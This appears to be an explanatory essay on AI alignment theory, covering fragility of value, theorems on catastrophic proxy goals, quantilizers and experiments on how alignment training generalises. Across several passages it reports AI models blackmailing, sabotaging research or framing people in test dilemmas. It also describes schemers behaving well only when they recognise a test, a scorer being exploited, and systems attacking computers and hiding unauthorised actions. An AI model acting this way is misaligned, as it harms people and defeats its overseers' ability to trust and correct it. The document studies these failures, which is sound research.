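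Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that by this standard human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace suggests that people make such omissions when they write down their values from memory, while a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind. Human values also differ from person to person, so a range of values may be acceptable, and the question is whether training can produce values within that range. Grace allows an exception for schemers, whose values could be arbitrarily far from the ones in their training.

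Yudkowsky and Grace are discussing different errors. Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so a claim about it is incomplete until someone specifies what changes, by how much, and how strongly the AI then acts on the result. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of a resource among ten things that people care about, and the value of the outcome is the geometric mean of the ten amounts (the tenth root of their product). The best division gives each thing 10 units and has a value of 10. If the AI leaves one thing out, that thing gets nothing and the value drops to zero. If the AI instead gives one thing half the proper weight, that thing gets 5.3 units and the value drops only to 9.8.

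How the ten things combine also matters. If the value were the sum of the square roots of the amounts, leaving one out would reduce it by only 5%.

In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formally modeled goals that omit something people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as treating human value as a function of several attributes of the world and giving conditions under which every goal that omits one attribute is catastrophic. Neth objected in a 2026 review that the model considers only a narrow range of errors, since an AI could take account of every attribute and still have a simpler idea of value than people do.

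### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

Suppose people and an AI each score every possible state of the world from 0 to 1, and their scores for any state differ by at most 0.05. Then people would score the AI's top state at most 0.1 below their own top state, because the AI can overrate the first by at most 0.05 and underrate the second by at most 0.05. Human values are therefore not fragile to errors of this kind, however powerful the AI is.

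No such guarantee exists if the scores instead agree exactly on all but a tiny share of states, because a single badly overrated state can break it. Similarly, an l-infinity limit on changes to a photograph restricts every pixel, whereas an l2 limit restricts only the total change and still allows a drastic change to one pixel.

Cross and colleagues study what can go wrong when training guarantees only some kind of approximate agreement between an AI's goal and human values. They call any goal that satisfies this guarantee a proxy. After training, the AI optimises the world for its own goal, and as its power grows, probability concentrates on the states it rates highest. They call a goal catastrophic if human value then falls to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

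| World | What training guarantees | When a catastrophic proxy exists |
|---|---|---|
| N states, none of them perfect | The scores differ on at most a share β of states | If β is at least 1/N |
| N states, m of them perfect | The same | If β is at least (m + 1)/N |
| Continuous | The scores differ by more than α with a probability below β | Always |

The first result, which assumes that the human scores are not all equal, can be proved in one line with an AI that rates the state people rate lowest at 1, above every other state. The AI's scores then differ from the human scores on one state in N, so only a guarantee of exact agreement rules out this proxy. If people consider m states perfect, the AI must also misjudge all of those, because any that it still rated 1 would be among its favourites. This second result requires the human scores to take at least three different values.

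The paper's example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People score letting both trains go straight at 0.9, the two ways of turning one train at 0.7 and 0.4, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. An AI that agrees on the first three but scores the crash at 1 is wrong about one state in four. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are about a million, so an AI could be wrong about only one state in a million and still score a catastrophe highest.

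In the continuous case, Cross and colleagues add a narrow spike to the human score at the worst state, so that the AI rates it 1. They must also slightly lower the scores of the states people like best so that the spike is higher, but a reduction smaller than α does not count as a disagreement. The spike can be as thin as the guarantee requires, so no choice of α and β is strict enough to rule it out.

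In many dimensions, even a wide spike can be easy to miss. A box that spans half of every axis fills about one part in 10³⁰ of a 100-dimensional cube. A broad, smooth bump could therefore mislead an AI over a wide range of situations and still almost never appear in an evenly spread sample. But evenly spread samples are a poor model of real tests, because people can aim tests at the situations they worry about.

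Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that cares about all the right attributes but trades them off differently. Suppose a and b are the amounts of two attributes, and they cannot add up to more than 10. People value a state at 2a + b, while the AI values it at a + 2b. People would choose a = 10 and b = 0, for a value of 20. The AI would choose a = 0 and b = 10, which people value at 10. Such an AI always chooses a state in which no attribute could increase without another decreasing. Under the theorem, human value can fall to its level in the worst such state, but no lower. In their restaurant example, the AI in that worst state serves as many meals as possible and ignores whether customers enjoy them.

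### From possible to likely

These theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say the theorems do not show that such proxies are likely. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the guarantee is strong. Estimating the likelihood of catastrophic proxies would require a prior, a rule for how often training produces each possible proxy. A prior that favors simple functions would be a natural choice, but they point out that each function's probability would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity. Like the counting argument, the proxy theorems therefore lack a measure over what training produces.

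The answer depends heavily on the prior, even for the railway. Suppose the AI misjudges one of the four states, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. It then prefers the crash only if it misjudges the crash state and scores it above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. If every score is instead off by at most 0.05, the AI never prefers the crash.

Strong optimisation can lead an AI to act on an error that testers would almost never encounter. Suppose one option in a million is a disaster that the AI rates above everything else, and the AI picks its highest-rated option from a random sample. The chance that it picks a disaster is 0.1% with a sample of 1,000 options, 63% with a million and 99.995% with ten million.

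Cross and colleagues suggest considering designs that optimise less, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top share q of options instead of taking the best. This multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q, so if q is 1%, the chance of disaster in the example is at most 1 in 10,000. The factor 1/q plays the same role as the density ceiling in the sphere theorem. A quantilizer does not protect against dangers that are common in the initial range of options.

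Grace's example is also limited because it doesn't test what happens when a system maximises a learned score. A face generator produces typical faces rather than searching for the picture that another network would rate most face-like. Salvatore and colleagues found that the pictures a network confidently assigns to a class include many that look like noise, so such a search may not return a face. A system can therefore learn from examples to produce good typical outputs without learning a score that is safe to maximise.

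Belrose and Pope make a similar point with an imaginary hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They argue that such a system would exploit flaws in its own scoring rather than plot to take over the hospital. This is a reasonable argument against scheming, but the system would still fail patients who need surgery.

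### What alignment training carries over

Nobody can yet calculate the measure that training induces, but researchers can train models and see how they behave in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did this with models from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

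| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows all showed the model behaving well in nearly the same situations, but the results differed fivefold. So, as the counting argument supposes, the actions in the data don't determine which model training selects. But the result looks nothing like a random draw from the possible goals, because the reasons in the examples had a large and repeatable effect. The quality of the advice data also mattered. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement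 of how Claude should behave).

Training on the advice data also improved behaviour the most on a separate set of alignment tests. Training on imitations of the dilemmas helped less on those tests, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the dilemmas themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

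Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned from human text when its safety training does not cover a situation. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which resembled the tests, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If they are right, the weight that training gives to different goals depends heavily on what people have written about AI, and nobody could learn this by counting possible goals.

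Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found similar carry-over for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. They had AI agents devise training methods, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

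Experience with Anthropic's most recent models is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that training on good data can generalize broadly, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers do not achieve this reliably.

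These results are evidence about behaviour, and a schemer would behave well in any test it recognised. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by using models trained on human text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have read about them. This method will not work for newer models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Lindsey adds that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their words reveal less about why they behave well.
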